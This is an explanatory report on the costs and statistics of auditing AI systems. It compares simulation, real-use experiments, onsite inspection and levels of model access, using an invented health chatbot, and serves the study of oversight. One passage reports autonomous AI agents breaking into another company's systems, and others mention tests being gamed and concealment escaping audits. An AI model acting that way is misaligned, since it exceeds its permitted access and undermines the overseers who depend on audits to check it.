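# What it costs to verify an AI system: simulated tests, experiments in real use and onsite inspection

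## What an AI audit checks and who pays for the checking

In an AI audit, someone other than the team that built an AI system checks the system, or the company that develops it, against stated claims or rules. Auditors may look at how a model answers questions, how well a company guards its software against theft, or whether managers follow the safety procedures they have published. The staff, computing power and time an audit needs depend heavily on whether the evidence comes from an artificial test, the system's real use or a visit to the company.

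In an invented example, a company offers the public a chatbot for health questions and claims that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice. An auditor could test the claim in a simulated environment, an artificial setting that resembles real use, where a program writes thousands of messages as a worried patient might and doctors grade the chatbot's replies. The auditor could also run an experiment in real use, with people who have real health questions. Or the auditor could make an onsite inspection, which means visiting the company's premises to read complaint files, logs of past conversations and internal test results, and to question the staff. Because the company is invented, any price given for its audit is an assumption.

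Simulated conversations are easy to repeat, but they are weak evidence if real patients write differently. Experiments with real users test the questions people actually ask, but some of those people may receive dangerous advice. The company's records, if it kept them, may cover far more conversations than any test could. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes poor logging and incomplete documentation as common obstacles, partly because developers in a fast-moving industry regard record-keeping as optional.

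### Claims, evidence and the three steps of an audit

The auditee is the company or body whose system the auditor examines. A claim is a statement about that system that could be true or false, and evidence is whatever the auditor gathers to decide which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" only for confirming a specific claim, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system. The chatbot company named a number, so its claim can be verified. But Brundage and colleagues find that leading AI developers' statements about how well their safeguards work tend to be too vague to check.

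An audit can be internal, done by a company's own audit staff, or external, done by outsiders. Internal auditors already know the product and can work with the developers to improve it. But Verma and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and do not regard them as independent.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides every audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the chatbot, development means deciding what counts as dangerous advice, where one conversation ends and the next begins, which version of the chatbot to test, and what sorts of patients to include. Collection means holding the conversations, or finding them in the company's files, and having doctors mark them. To judge the evidence, the auditor compares the rate of dangerous conversations with the claim, decides whether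 the evidence is enough or more tests are needed, and writes the report.

The steps differ considerably in how much work they need. Stein and colleagues estimated the staff time for an audit of a single large general-purpose model in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time. For the part that covers the company's governance, they estimated that documenting quality procedures takes one FTE two to eight weeks and documenting risk procedures takes one FTE one to four weeks. Collecting the information therefore takes 3 to 12 person-weeks, while assessing it takes fewer than 2. Meetings and coordination add another 1 to 4 person-weeks, which are easy to overlook in a budget. Tests of how people interact with a model need more staff, up to five FTE for a month, or 10 to 100 FTE if the risks prove critical. Stein and colleagues call their estimates rough first approximations,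 and they date from early 2024, so the proportions are more useful than the totals.

### The parts of the cost

Verification cost means all the resources needed to establish whether a claim about a system is true, including those that don't appear in the auditor's accounts. Stein and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the cost of establishing that an auditee conforms to rules. They gauge it by invasiveness, meaning how far the test procedure reaches into the auditee's premises, systems or live operations.

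| Part of the cost | In the chatbot audit | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor labour | Planning, interviews, analysis, the report | The auditor, who recovers it from a fee or grant |
| Computing | Running the chatbot and the simulated patients | The auditor, or the auditee if it gives free use of the system |
| Building the test | Patient profiles, marking rules, software | The auditor, or several clients if the test is reusable |
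| Participants | Recruiting and paying users | Whoever funds the experiment |
| Auditee's staff time | Finding records, answering questions, escorting visitors | The auditee |
| Security measures | Guarded computers, reading rooms, confidentiality agreements | Mostly the auditee |
| Delay | Later release of a new version | The auditee, and customers who wait for it |
| Harm or exposure | A user follows bad advice; a trade secret or a patient's record leaks | Users, patients and the auditee |

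Half of these entries fall wholly or mostly on the auditee or on people outside the audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains how the auditee's share arises. The company has to set up safeguards before outsiders can examine a sensitive model, and the few employees with the right experience may be too busy to do it. A longer evaluation takes up more of the supervising employees' time and can conflict with the release schedule. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit these burdens by adopting practices from other industries, such as appointing one person to deal with the auditors, or by adopting common standards so that the two sides spend less time negotiating terms.

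Legislators have begun to decide who pays for AI audits. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring large developers of the most advanced AI to retain an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer pays the auditor's fee and must also hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Finding and preparing those materials takes staff time. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the state's law after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts.

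An auditor who depends on the auditee for income has a reason to please it. The Illinois bill addressed this by barring any payment that depends on the audit's result, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law firm McDermott's account of the bill before it was signed. Under that rule, the company could still choose a lenient auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues cite "rubber stamping" by financial auditors before the 2008 crisis as a warning. They report that philanthropy and payments from AI companies currently fund the organisations that assess advanced AI. They list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well each would work.

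### Cost, price, and the effect of more trials

The cost of an audit is the resources it uses, which can differ greatly from its price, the amount the auditor invoices. An auditor with a charitable grant may charge nothing, and such unpaid audits are one reason fee data are scarce. The auditor's invoice also leaves out the week that the chatbot company's engineers spent retrieving old logs.

Published totals seldom make clear whether they cover the auditor's costs, the auditee's or both. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit of one advanced AI system, lasting from several weeks to a few months. They put a deeper audit over many months at $1 million or more, and continuous oversight at several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to all three figures and do not break them down, so a reader cannot tell how much, if any, covers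 the auditee's own effort.

A budget becomes easier to check once it separates fixed cost, spent once to set a test up, from cost per trial, which each further observation adds. A trial is one run, conversation or case that counts as a single observation. Then:

total cost = fixed cost + number of trials × cost per trial

Suppose a test costs $20,000 to set up and $2 per trial. A thousand trials would cost $22,000, or $22 each, and ten thousand would cost $40,000, or $4 each. Running ten times as many trials less than doubles the total cost, and the average cost per trial keeps falling towards $2 as the number of trials grows.

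*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of how to tell real self-improvement in AI models from noise, reports a computing bill of $3,171 for 3.44 million generated answers. Building the measuring apparatus, a fixed cost, accounted for 13% of it. Generating answers was the largest expense, because the researchers posed 1,163 problems 128 times each at four stages of a model's training, or about 600,000 answers for every model version studied. The three main audits cost $1,465 for 1.8 million answers, less than a tenth of a cent each. These figures cover a hosted computing service but not the researchers' pay. Including salaries would probably make the fixed share much larger.

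A single trial can also involve more work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent that inspects the tasks in a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI. Checking 500 tasks costs roughly $200 to $400, or 40 to 80 cents per task, which is some 500 to 1,000 times the price of one answer in *Phantom Gains*. Harder tasks cost more because the agent takes 10 to 15 turns to check them instead of about 6. For the health chatbot, the main expense would more likely be human labor. If a doctor has to read every conversation, the doctor's time will cost far more per trial than the computing. In an onsite inspection, the costs of arranging entry, security and interviews are mostly fixed, and each additional file adds only the time to read it.

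The formula should also include harm, although harm is hard to express in money. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, an experiment with 10,000 real conversations will give patients dangerous advice in about ten of them. A simulation of the same size would produce about as many dangerous conversations without exposing any patients to them.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

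The cost of an audit also depends on how much access the auditee gives the auditor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs, such as messages and replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have chosen. White-box access is access to the full internals, so the auditor can read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), follow the intermediate calculations behind a reply, and retrain the model to see how it then behaves.

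Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. The chatbot company's complaint files belong in this category. An inspector can therefore spend a week on the premises reading records without examining the model's internals.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and makes repeated queries straightforward. Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit, because auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. The claim about the health chatbot concerns what users read,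 so black-box access could be enough to check it, as long as the auditor tests the version the public uses and the company cannot recognise the test. Other claims, such as whether a model is lying, may require access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access, data and computing power can partly substitute for one another, though how far depends on the question.

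Deeper access raises several of the costs in the table. Charnock and colleagues point out that even seeing a model's word probabilities can let an outsider work out its size and design, so the company has more to protect and more to lose from a leak.

### Why the cost matters

Cost partly determines which claims get checked. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily examine what is easiest to assess and miss what is riskiest. They find that outside assessments of AI concentrate on models and pay little attention to how companies manage risk. Limits on time and access can narrow even an urgent inquiry. Goyal and colleagues report that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven agreed questions to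 answer and could not query the main model involved. These limits may be due to confidentiality, expense or both.

Cost also affects how often auditors can check a system. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks. If the chatbot company releases a new version every month, an auditor can rerun a simulated test for little more than the cost of its trials, but an experiment in real use needs participants and their consent each time.

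Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies were more involved where verification was costly, information was sensitive and the potential harm was great. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in collecting evidence, judging it and supervising the process. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises them. Nine cases can show an association but not its cause, and the study did not measure whether the audits worked. Stein and colleagues still recommend a similar division for advanced AI. Public bodies would be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests of critical risks, while private firms under public oversight would handle governance checks and standardised black-box tests.

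## Choosing a procedure by how invasive it is

Stein and colleagues wanted to compare the cost of verification across the nine industries they studied, but they could not get data on what an average audit costs in each. They instead used the invasiveness of the test procedure as a proxy for cost, and worked out invasiveness mainly from each industry's audit rules. They reasoned that an experiment in the place where people really use a product takes substantially more resources than a simulation of that place. Anyone planning an AI audit can use the resulting scale to rank the options roughly before asking for prices.

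### Five procedures and three ratings

The scale distinguishes five procedures. The least invasive is checking the logic from outside, which for the health chatbot would mean testing whether the company's conclusion follows from its own figures. Suppose the company reports 40 dangerous conversations in 50,000, or 0.8 per 1,000. If its staff read only 20,000 of those conversations, the rate among those they read is 2 per 1,000, and the figures don't support the company's conclusion. The auditor can discover this without visiting the company, by asking how many conversations its staff read.

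Simulating the place of use comes next. For example, a program might write messages like those of worried patients. An experiment in a proxy environment happens in a real setting that stands in for the place of use, such as a laboratory or a test bench. Volunteers might come to a university clinic and ask the chatbot about symptoms from a script, while a nurse sits beside them to correct any bad advice. Onsite inspection is more invasive than this, and an experiment in the place of use, with actual patients, is the most invasive procedure.

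Stein and colleagues turn these procedures into three ratings. An industry scores low if its audits use only simulation, outside checks of logic, or both. It scores high if they include experiments in the place of use. It scores medium if its audits fall between these two, typically by combining an onsite inspection with simulation and outside checks. The ratings include experiments in a proxy environment only alongside an inspection, so the scale gives little guidance on an audit that relies on laboratory tests alone.

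The table shows how they rated a typical audit in each industry as of 2024. The rules are American, except those for online platforms, which come from the European Union.

| Industry and subject of the audit | Procedures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: airworthiness of civil aircraft | Onsite inspection, experiments in the place of use | High |
| Life sciences: medical software | Experiments in a proxy environment, onsite inspection, experiments in the place of use | High |
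| Accounting: annual reports of public companies | Outside checks of logic, onsite inspection | Medium |
| Telecoms: radio devices | Experiments in a proxy environment, onsite inspection | Medium |
| Nuclear energy: cybersecurity | Simulation, onsite inspection (with a question mark) | Medium |
| Large online platforms | Outside checks of logic, simulation, onsite inspection | Medium |
| Finance: risk ratings of securities | Outside checks of logic, simulation | Low |
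| Defence contractors: cybersecurity | Simulation | Low |
| Power grids: cybersecurity | Simulation (with a question mark) | Low |
| Advanced AI | Simulation, experiments in a proxy environment, onsite inspection | Medium, possibly high |

A subject with a low rating can still be dangerous or secret. Stein and colleagues scored the sensitivity of the information separately, and the two scores often differ. Power grids and defence contractors have low verification costs but highly sensitive information. Medical software has few restrictions on sharing information, but its verification cost is high because audits include experiments where the software is used.

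Advanced AI's rating is a range because the field had no settled audit regime in 2024. Under the scale's rules, a requirement to study real users alone would raise the rating from medium to high.

### How AI audits differ among themselves

A single rating for advanced AI covers very different kinds of work. Stein and colleagues divide this work into five types of audit, which differ in the evidence they need and in who can gather it.

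| Type of audit | What the auditor does | How the evidence is gathered | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Gives the model standard tasks, such as multiple-choice questions | Black-box, automated | Machine-learning engineers |
| Adversarial tests | Tries to make the model produce harmful or unintended output | Grey-box or white-box, by hand | Machine-learning experts and experts in the danger concerned |
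| Systemic-impact studies | Studies how people use the model and what effects it has on them | Black-box or from usage data, by hand | Social scientists |
| Security audits | Tests the protection of software, data and buildings | Inspections, partly by hand | Security professionals |
| Governance audits | Examines how the company manages risk and quality | Documents, partly by hand | Compliance auditors |

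Benchmarks are quicker and more standardised than other tests of a model. Stein and colleagues describe adversarial tests, systemic-impact studies and security audits as unstandardised and say they require a lot of expertise, time and resources. Later in the paper, though, they recommend private auditors for security work partly because it is "more standardized" and draws on mature practice in other industries. Both descriptions may be fair, since testing a company's network for weaknesses is routine but protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service is not. A security audit may therefore be expensive even though security firms are easy to hire.

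The scale does not capture every difference among the five types. An automated benchmark and an adversarial test by a team of biologists would both score low if run in an artificial setting, although the biologists' test needs far more skilled labour and may need access to the model's internals. Invasiveness on this scale depends on where a test happens, whereas black-box, grey-box and white-box access describe what the auditor can see. These can vary separately, since an auditor could study a model's weights over a secure connection without entering the building, or spend a week there without seeing the weights.

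For the health chatbot, simulated conversations rate low for invasiveness, a visit to read the complaint files and logs rates medium, and an experiment with real patients rates high. An audit that used both the simulation and the visit would still rate medium, because the most invasive procedure sets the rating, but the auditor would have to pay for both.

### What the scale cannot tell a budget

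The ratings rank industries by verification cost but don't give amounts. Stein and colleagues score low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 so that they can average verification cost with six other features of each industry. They chose the equal steps between scores rather than measuring them. The scores therefore don't show that an aviation audit costs three times as much as a check on a defence contractor, and the true ratio could be 2 or 200.

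Most industries use several procedures at once, so the ratings also cannot show the cost of any single procedure. For example, aviation and life sciences share a high rating, although life sciences uses experiments in a proxy environment in addition to the two procedures that aviation uses.

Two ratings depend on entries that Stein and colleagues marked with a question mark. Power grids have only one entry, and it is marked. For nuclear cybersecurity, the marked entry is onsite inspection. Without it, only simulation would remain and the rating would fall to low. The paper's main text uses nuclear cybersecurity as its worked example but omits the question mark, giving the entry as "Inspections and simulations".

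Stein and colleagues say that the cut-offs for their ratings are "somewhat arbitrary" and depend on the industries they chose. Another weakness is that the ratings rely mainly on audit rules, which show what procedures an auditor must follow but not how many days they take. Public staffing is one of the few figures available for comparison, and it doesn't follow the ratings closely. For each billion dollars of revenue in the relevant market, Stein and colleagues estimate about 14 public auditors for power grids, which are rated low, and fewer than 7 for medical devices, which are rated high. This is only a partial check because private auditors do much of the work in some industries, but it doesn't support reading the ratings as costs.

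### Why a more invasive test can be cheaper

Invasiveness measures how far a test reaches, but a test's cost also depends on its size. Suppose two inspectors each charge $1,500 a day and spend four days reading the chatbot company's files. Their fee is $12,000, while a simulated test of 10,000 conversations would cost $40,000 at the prices used earlier. All these prices are assumed, but the result does not depend much on them. A short visit to answer a narrow question will often cost the auditor less than a large simulation with a new set of patient profiles.

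Real visits can be short too. Three people were at OpenAI for six days in all to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days, not counting preparation and writing. The limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes longer, although it relies mainly on remote access to the model.

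The invasiveness of a procedure is a better guide to the burden on the audited company and the public than to the auditor's bill. An onsite visit takes up the company's staff time and an experiment in real use can harm patients, while a simulation needs little beyond access to the chatbot. A budget should therefore estimate this burden separately from the auditor's bill.

A less invasive test may also need more data. Goyal and colleagues found that data can partly substitute for access, so a company unwilling to open its model might offer more queries instead. This would make the audit less invasive but possibly more expensive, because the auditor would have to pay for the extra queries unless the company provided them free.

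### The least invasive procedure that can settle the claim

Each step up the scale adds burdens for the auditee and sometimes dangers for the public, so it is sensible to use the least invasive procedure that can settle the claim. To find it, the auditor writes down what result would show the claim to be true and what result would show it to be false, then works up the scale until a procedure could produce such a result. Even an inexpensive, minimally invasive procedure wastes money if it would give the same result whether the claim was true or false.

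Some procedures, such as checking the chatbot company's arithmetic, can refute a claim but can't confirm it. If the company divided by the wrong total, its evidence doesn't support the claim, and the auditor can send it back at almost no cost. Even if the arithmetic is right, the auditor still doesn't know whether the staff who marked the conversations recognised dangerous advice. Such a check is worth running early because it might save the cost of everything after it.

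The simulation can settle a claim about how the chatbot answers a defined set of messages. The company's claim is about conversations with the public, so the simulation can settle it only if the simulated patients write enough like real ones. The logs kept at the company's premises contain real conversations, and reading them exposes no new patient to bad advice. If the logs are complete and the company has not changed the chatbot since, an inspection could settle the claim without an experiment. The auditor would need to run an experiment with real patients only if the logs were missing, selective or out of date, or if the claim concerned something that logs do not record, such as whether a patient acted on the advice.

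Evidence from other audits supports the rule for some claims. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, seeing inside a model added little to a fairness audit because the outputs already contained most of what the auditor needed. The audit compared the model's average predictions for two groups.

### The last-resort rule in the EU AI Act

European law applies a version of the rule to the model itself. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, part of the EU's AI Act, sets out how a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, examines a high-risk AI system before it goes on the market. The annex does not cover the Act's separate procedure in which the provider, the company responsible for the system, checks its own conformity.

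The notified body first examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data used to train, validate and test the system, but only as far as its task requires. The provider may give this access remotely. If the notified body still has doubts after reading the documents, it can require more evidence or tests from the provider. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.

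A notified body may access the trained model and its parameters only as a last resort. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system conforms to the Act. The body must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies after the provider grants access.

The annex treats the provider's premises differently. The provider must admit the notified body to the places where it designs, develops and tests the system, so that the notified body can check that the provider follows its approved quality procedures. These visits need not be a last resort. The notified body must also audit the provider periodically, and may run further tests of the system during these audits. An onsite inspection, medium on Stein and colleagues' scale, is therefore a normal part of supervision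 under the annex, while a white-box test is exceptional even though an expert could run it remotely. The drafters evidently ranked procedures more by what the provider could lose than by where they take place.

The last-resort condition protects trade secrets, but it can make an audit longer and more expensive when the cheaper methods were never likely to work. A notified body that suspects from the start that it will need to examine the model's internals must still try the alternatives and document why they failed. The annex does not specify how many tests amount to exhausting all other reasonable means, so a provider can argue that one more test would be enough.

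### The case that cheap procedures miss what matters

Critics of light-touch audits argue that a procedure can be cheap because it avoids the places where the problems are. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this problem an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion reached by treating part of a company or system as the whole. An audit could be correct about what it examined and still mislead people about the risk. For example, an auditor might test the chatbot on the company's website while a hospital uses a version with weaker filters. The company might change a filter the week after the audit. A chatbot that is safe in conversation might become dangerous once the company connects it to software that orders medicines. The company might also protect its website well but leave the patient records behind it poorly protected.

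Brundage and colleagues also describe what audits of different depths can detect. Their "limited assurance" audit gives the auditor black-box access to several versions of a system, some extra outputs such as word probabilities, and a small amount of internal information. It can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, but the auditor largely accepts what the company says, so it cannot detect deliberate concealment or a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. "Moderate assurance" adds grey-box access, internal records and interviews across several departments, and can catch a company that reports only its favourable test results.

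Brundage and colleagues think an auditor needs "high assurance" to catch most concealment. This means an engagement of several years, with white-box access and the authority to examine any part of the company. Their "very high assurance" adds unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware, and is meant to withstand determined deception. In January 2026 they judged high assurance to be very difficult at best and very high assurance infeasible. Their claims about what each kind of audit should be able to find are judgements, based partly on experience in other industries. Nobody has yet planted known faults in AI companies and counted how many each kind of audit uncovers.

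Regulators increasingly ask for access to test environments to examine companies' algorithms, but *The reality gap*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, questions how far a simulated environment can reproduce a live market. The same question applies to simulated patients.

For some claims, more testing does not help unless the auditor has a minimum level of access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that an auditor needs a certain amount of access to give "reasonable" assurance and can offer only limited assurance without it. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, when a developer secretly substituted the model's answer to a different question, an auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made.

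The burden of deeper access also depends on what the auditor wants to see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* finds that the case for unrestricted access is strongest for information about the company's structure, because withholding it makes governance audits superficial and sharing it poses only a modest risk to the company's reputation. Access to model weights carries the highest security risk, but without it auditors lose assurance about the model itself. An auditor can therefore ask for organisation charts and decision records early, and ask for the weights only after less invasive methods have failed.

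Companies often object that access would expose their intellectual property. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, argues that other industries have the same concern and still admit auditors. It cites a joint international audit programme for medical devices, in which regulators have full access to the systems under audit. Nearly three-quarters of the AI audits in the review were internal, perhaps because insiders already had the access they needed. The comparison with medical devices shows that broad access is workable, but it is less persuasive for model weights. Stein and colleagues rated the information in medical software audits as low in sensitivity, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards.

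These objections are strongest against an auditor who starts with the cheapest procedure and stops when the system passes. They are weaker when the claim is narrow and the auditor has checked that the procedure could have exposed a failure. The chatbot company's claim concerns only one product's answers, so most of what Brundage and colleagues want to know about a whole company falls outside it. The different version in use at the hospital is still relevant if the company's claim covers it.

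Concealment is harder to deal with, because an auditor who moves up the scale one step at a time gives a dishonest company time to prepare for the next. Brundage and colleagues suggest more demanding audits where the risks are more worrying or where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. If a large hospital contract depended on the chatbot's result, the auditor might inspect the logs first, at short notice, then use simulated conversations to test the kinds of question patients had rarely asked.

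## Deciding how many trials and how much access a claim needs

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 simulated conversations with the health chatbot, and the doctors who grade them find no dangerous advice. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 1,000 would produce this result about 37% of the time, so the company can't present it as proof that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. To support that claim, the auditor needs more than 1,000 trials, and should work out how many before agreeing on a budget.

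### Showing that a failure is rare

If a system fails at rate p, its chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Auditors commonly work at 95% confidence. This means running enough trials that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would come through without a failure at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

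The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For the chatbot's claim, p is 0.001, so the exact formula gives 2,995 conversations, all of which must be free of dangerous advice.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
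| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A claim that is ten times stronger needs about ten times as many trials, while moving from 95% to 99% confidence adds only about half as many again. At 95% confidence, a chatbot that doesn't meet the claim has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This doesn't mean that a chatbot that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the claim, because that chance also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

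Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, checked whether eight widely used sets of test prompts are large enough to detect rare failures reliably. Seven are large enough for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000, since the largest has 2,100 prompts. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 would show no failures on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, about 59% of the time. A result of no failures on AdvBench shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 174. Kaur recommends that developers publish that bound instead of reporting that they saw no harmful output.

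The choice of 95% is a convention. Kaur would set the standard by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe system with the harm of delaying a safe one. Suppose a regulator thinks the first mistake is 100 times worse than the second, and initially considers a model equally likely to fail 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 2,000. The regulator would need 9,204 clean trials before allowing the release, about three times the usual number.

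An honest company could also easily fail a test that allows no dangerous conversations. If its chatbot's true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the rate in the claim, the chatbot would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 conversations without a dangerous one. The auditor can plan a larger test that allows a few. Allowing one raises the number of conversations needed to about 4,740, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. To give a company with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 a better than 80% chance of passing, the auditor would need about 19,400 conversations and would allow up to 12 dangerous ones.

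The auditor has to decide before the test how many failures to allow. Suppose the plan was to run 2,995 conversations and allow no failures, but one conversation is dangerous, so the auditor extends the test to 4,740 under the one-failure rule. A chatbot that produces dangerous conversations at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to almost 8%.

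### Comparing two groups

Some claims compare two rates. Suppose the chatbot tells 50% of English-speaking patients to see a doctor and 55% of Spanish-speaking patients with the same symptoms. The auditor wants a test with 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases per group is:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475) + 0.842 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ 0.05²

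The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, the 0.842 comes from the 80% power, and 0.525 is the average of the two rates. The formula gives about 1,570 cases per group, or 3,140 in all. Because it divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference quadruples the number of cases needed. Telling 50% from 52.5% would take about 6,280 per group.

Comparisons need especially large samples when both rates are low. A company might say that an update has halved its rate of harmful answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Kaur calculates that detecting this with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts for each version, although 299 prompts with no harmful answers would be enough to show that one version's rate is below 1 in 100. If the update had halved a rate of 1 in 1,000, each version would need about 37,000 prompts. An auditor can therefore save a lot of money by asking whether the client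 needs to know that the new version is better, or only that it is good enough.

### When real use cannot supply enough trials

The rule of three works for miles driven as well as for conversations. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. Google's test fleet of 55 cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

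Kalra and Paddock converted the distances into time by assuming a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
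| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The second row is so much larger than the first because estimating a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures, or (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². At about one death per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, and a lower death rate would require even more. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe with respect to deaths and injuries, and that developers would also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies. A larger fleet shortens the times in proportion but doesn't reduce the miles needed.

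*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that this reasoning considers only a car's accident-free miles. Nobody would put a car on the road without earlier evidence that it is safe, so the driving should add to that evidence. Including the earlier evidence can reduce the number of miles needed, but the message concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on how good the earlier evidence was. For the chatbot, an auditor could ask for fewer conversations if they trusted the company's internal tests, but not if they had been hired because nobody trusted those tests.

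A popular chatbot may hold 300,000 conversations in a day, so time is less of an obstacle for chatbots than for cars. The main obstacles are grading the conversations and the harm they do. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000 conversations, measuring that rate to within 20% in real use would take about 96,000 conversations, about 96 of which would contain dangerous advice.

### What counts as one trial

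The formulas assume that the trials are independent, but an auditor can easily violate this by accident. Writing 3,000 different simulated patients takes a lot of work, so the auditor might write 300 and run each one ten times. A chatbot that handles a patient with chest pain safely the first time will probably do so the other nine times, so the auditor learns little from those nine runs about how it handles patients with other complaints.

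*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability (2026)* analyses one set of results twice, once treating every run as a separate task and once grouping the runs by task. Both analyses give the same average score, but their margins of error differ. Treating every run as a separate task is a mistake because repeating a task makes the estimate for that task more precise but doesn't add new tasks.

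The size of the problem depends on how much the runs of one scenario resemble each other. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations (2025)* explains as the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of the same task. At 0, repeated runs are as good as new scenarios. At 1, every run of a scenario gives the same result, so repeats are worthless. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the intraclass correlation:

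effective number of trials = number of runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten runs per patient, the auditor's 3,000 conversations provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about as much as 545 if it is 0.5. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate when used in the formula for rare failures, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. The approximation is probably good enough for planning a budget.

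Correlations in practice can be much higher than 0.1. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version) (2026)*, a study of small AI models that write code, one model attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Variation between runs of the same task made up 34% of the total variation, which implies a correlation of about 0.66. By the formula above, the first 512 runs were equivalent to about 172 independent trials. Doubling the number of runs to 1,024 on the same tasks raised this only to about 182.

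Repeats are still useful for detecting changes in a system. In the same study, the total score varied less between sessions than it would have if all the runs had been independent, which made a small change in the score on those 128 tasks easier to detect. An auditor can therefore reuse a fixed set of patients to check whether an update has changed the chatbot's answers to them, but should spend the money on new patients when the aim is to estimate how often the chatbot endangers the public.

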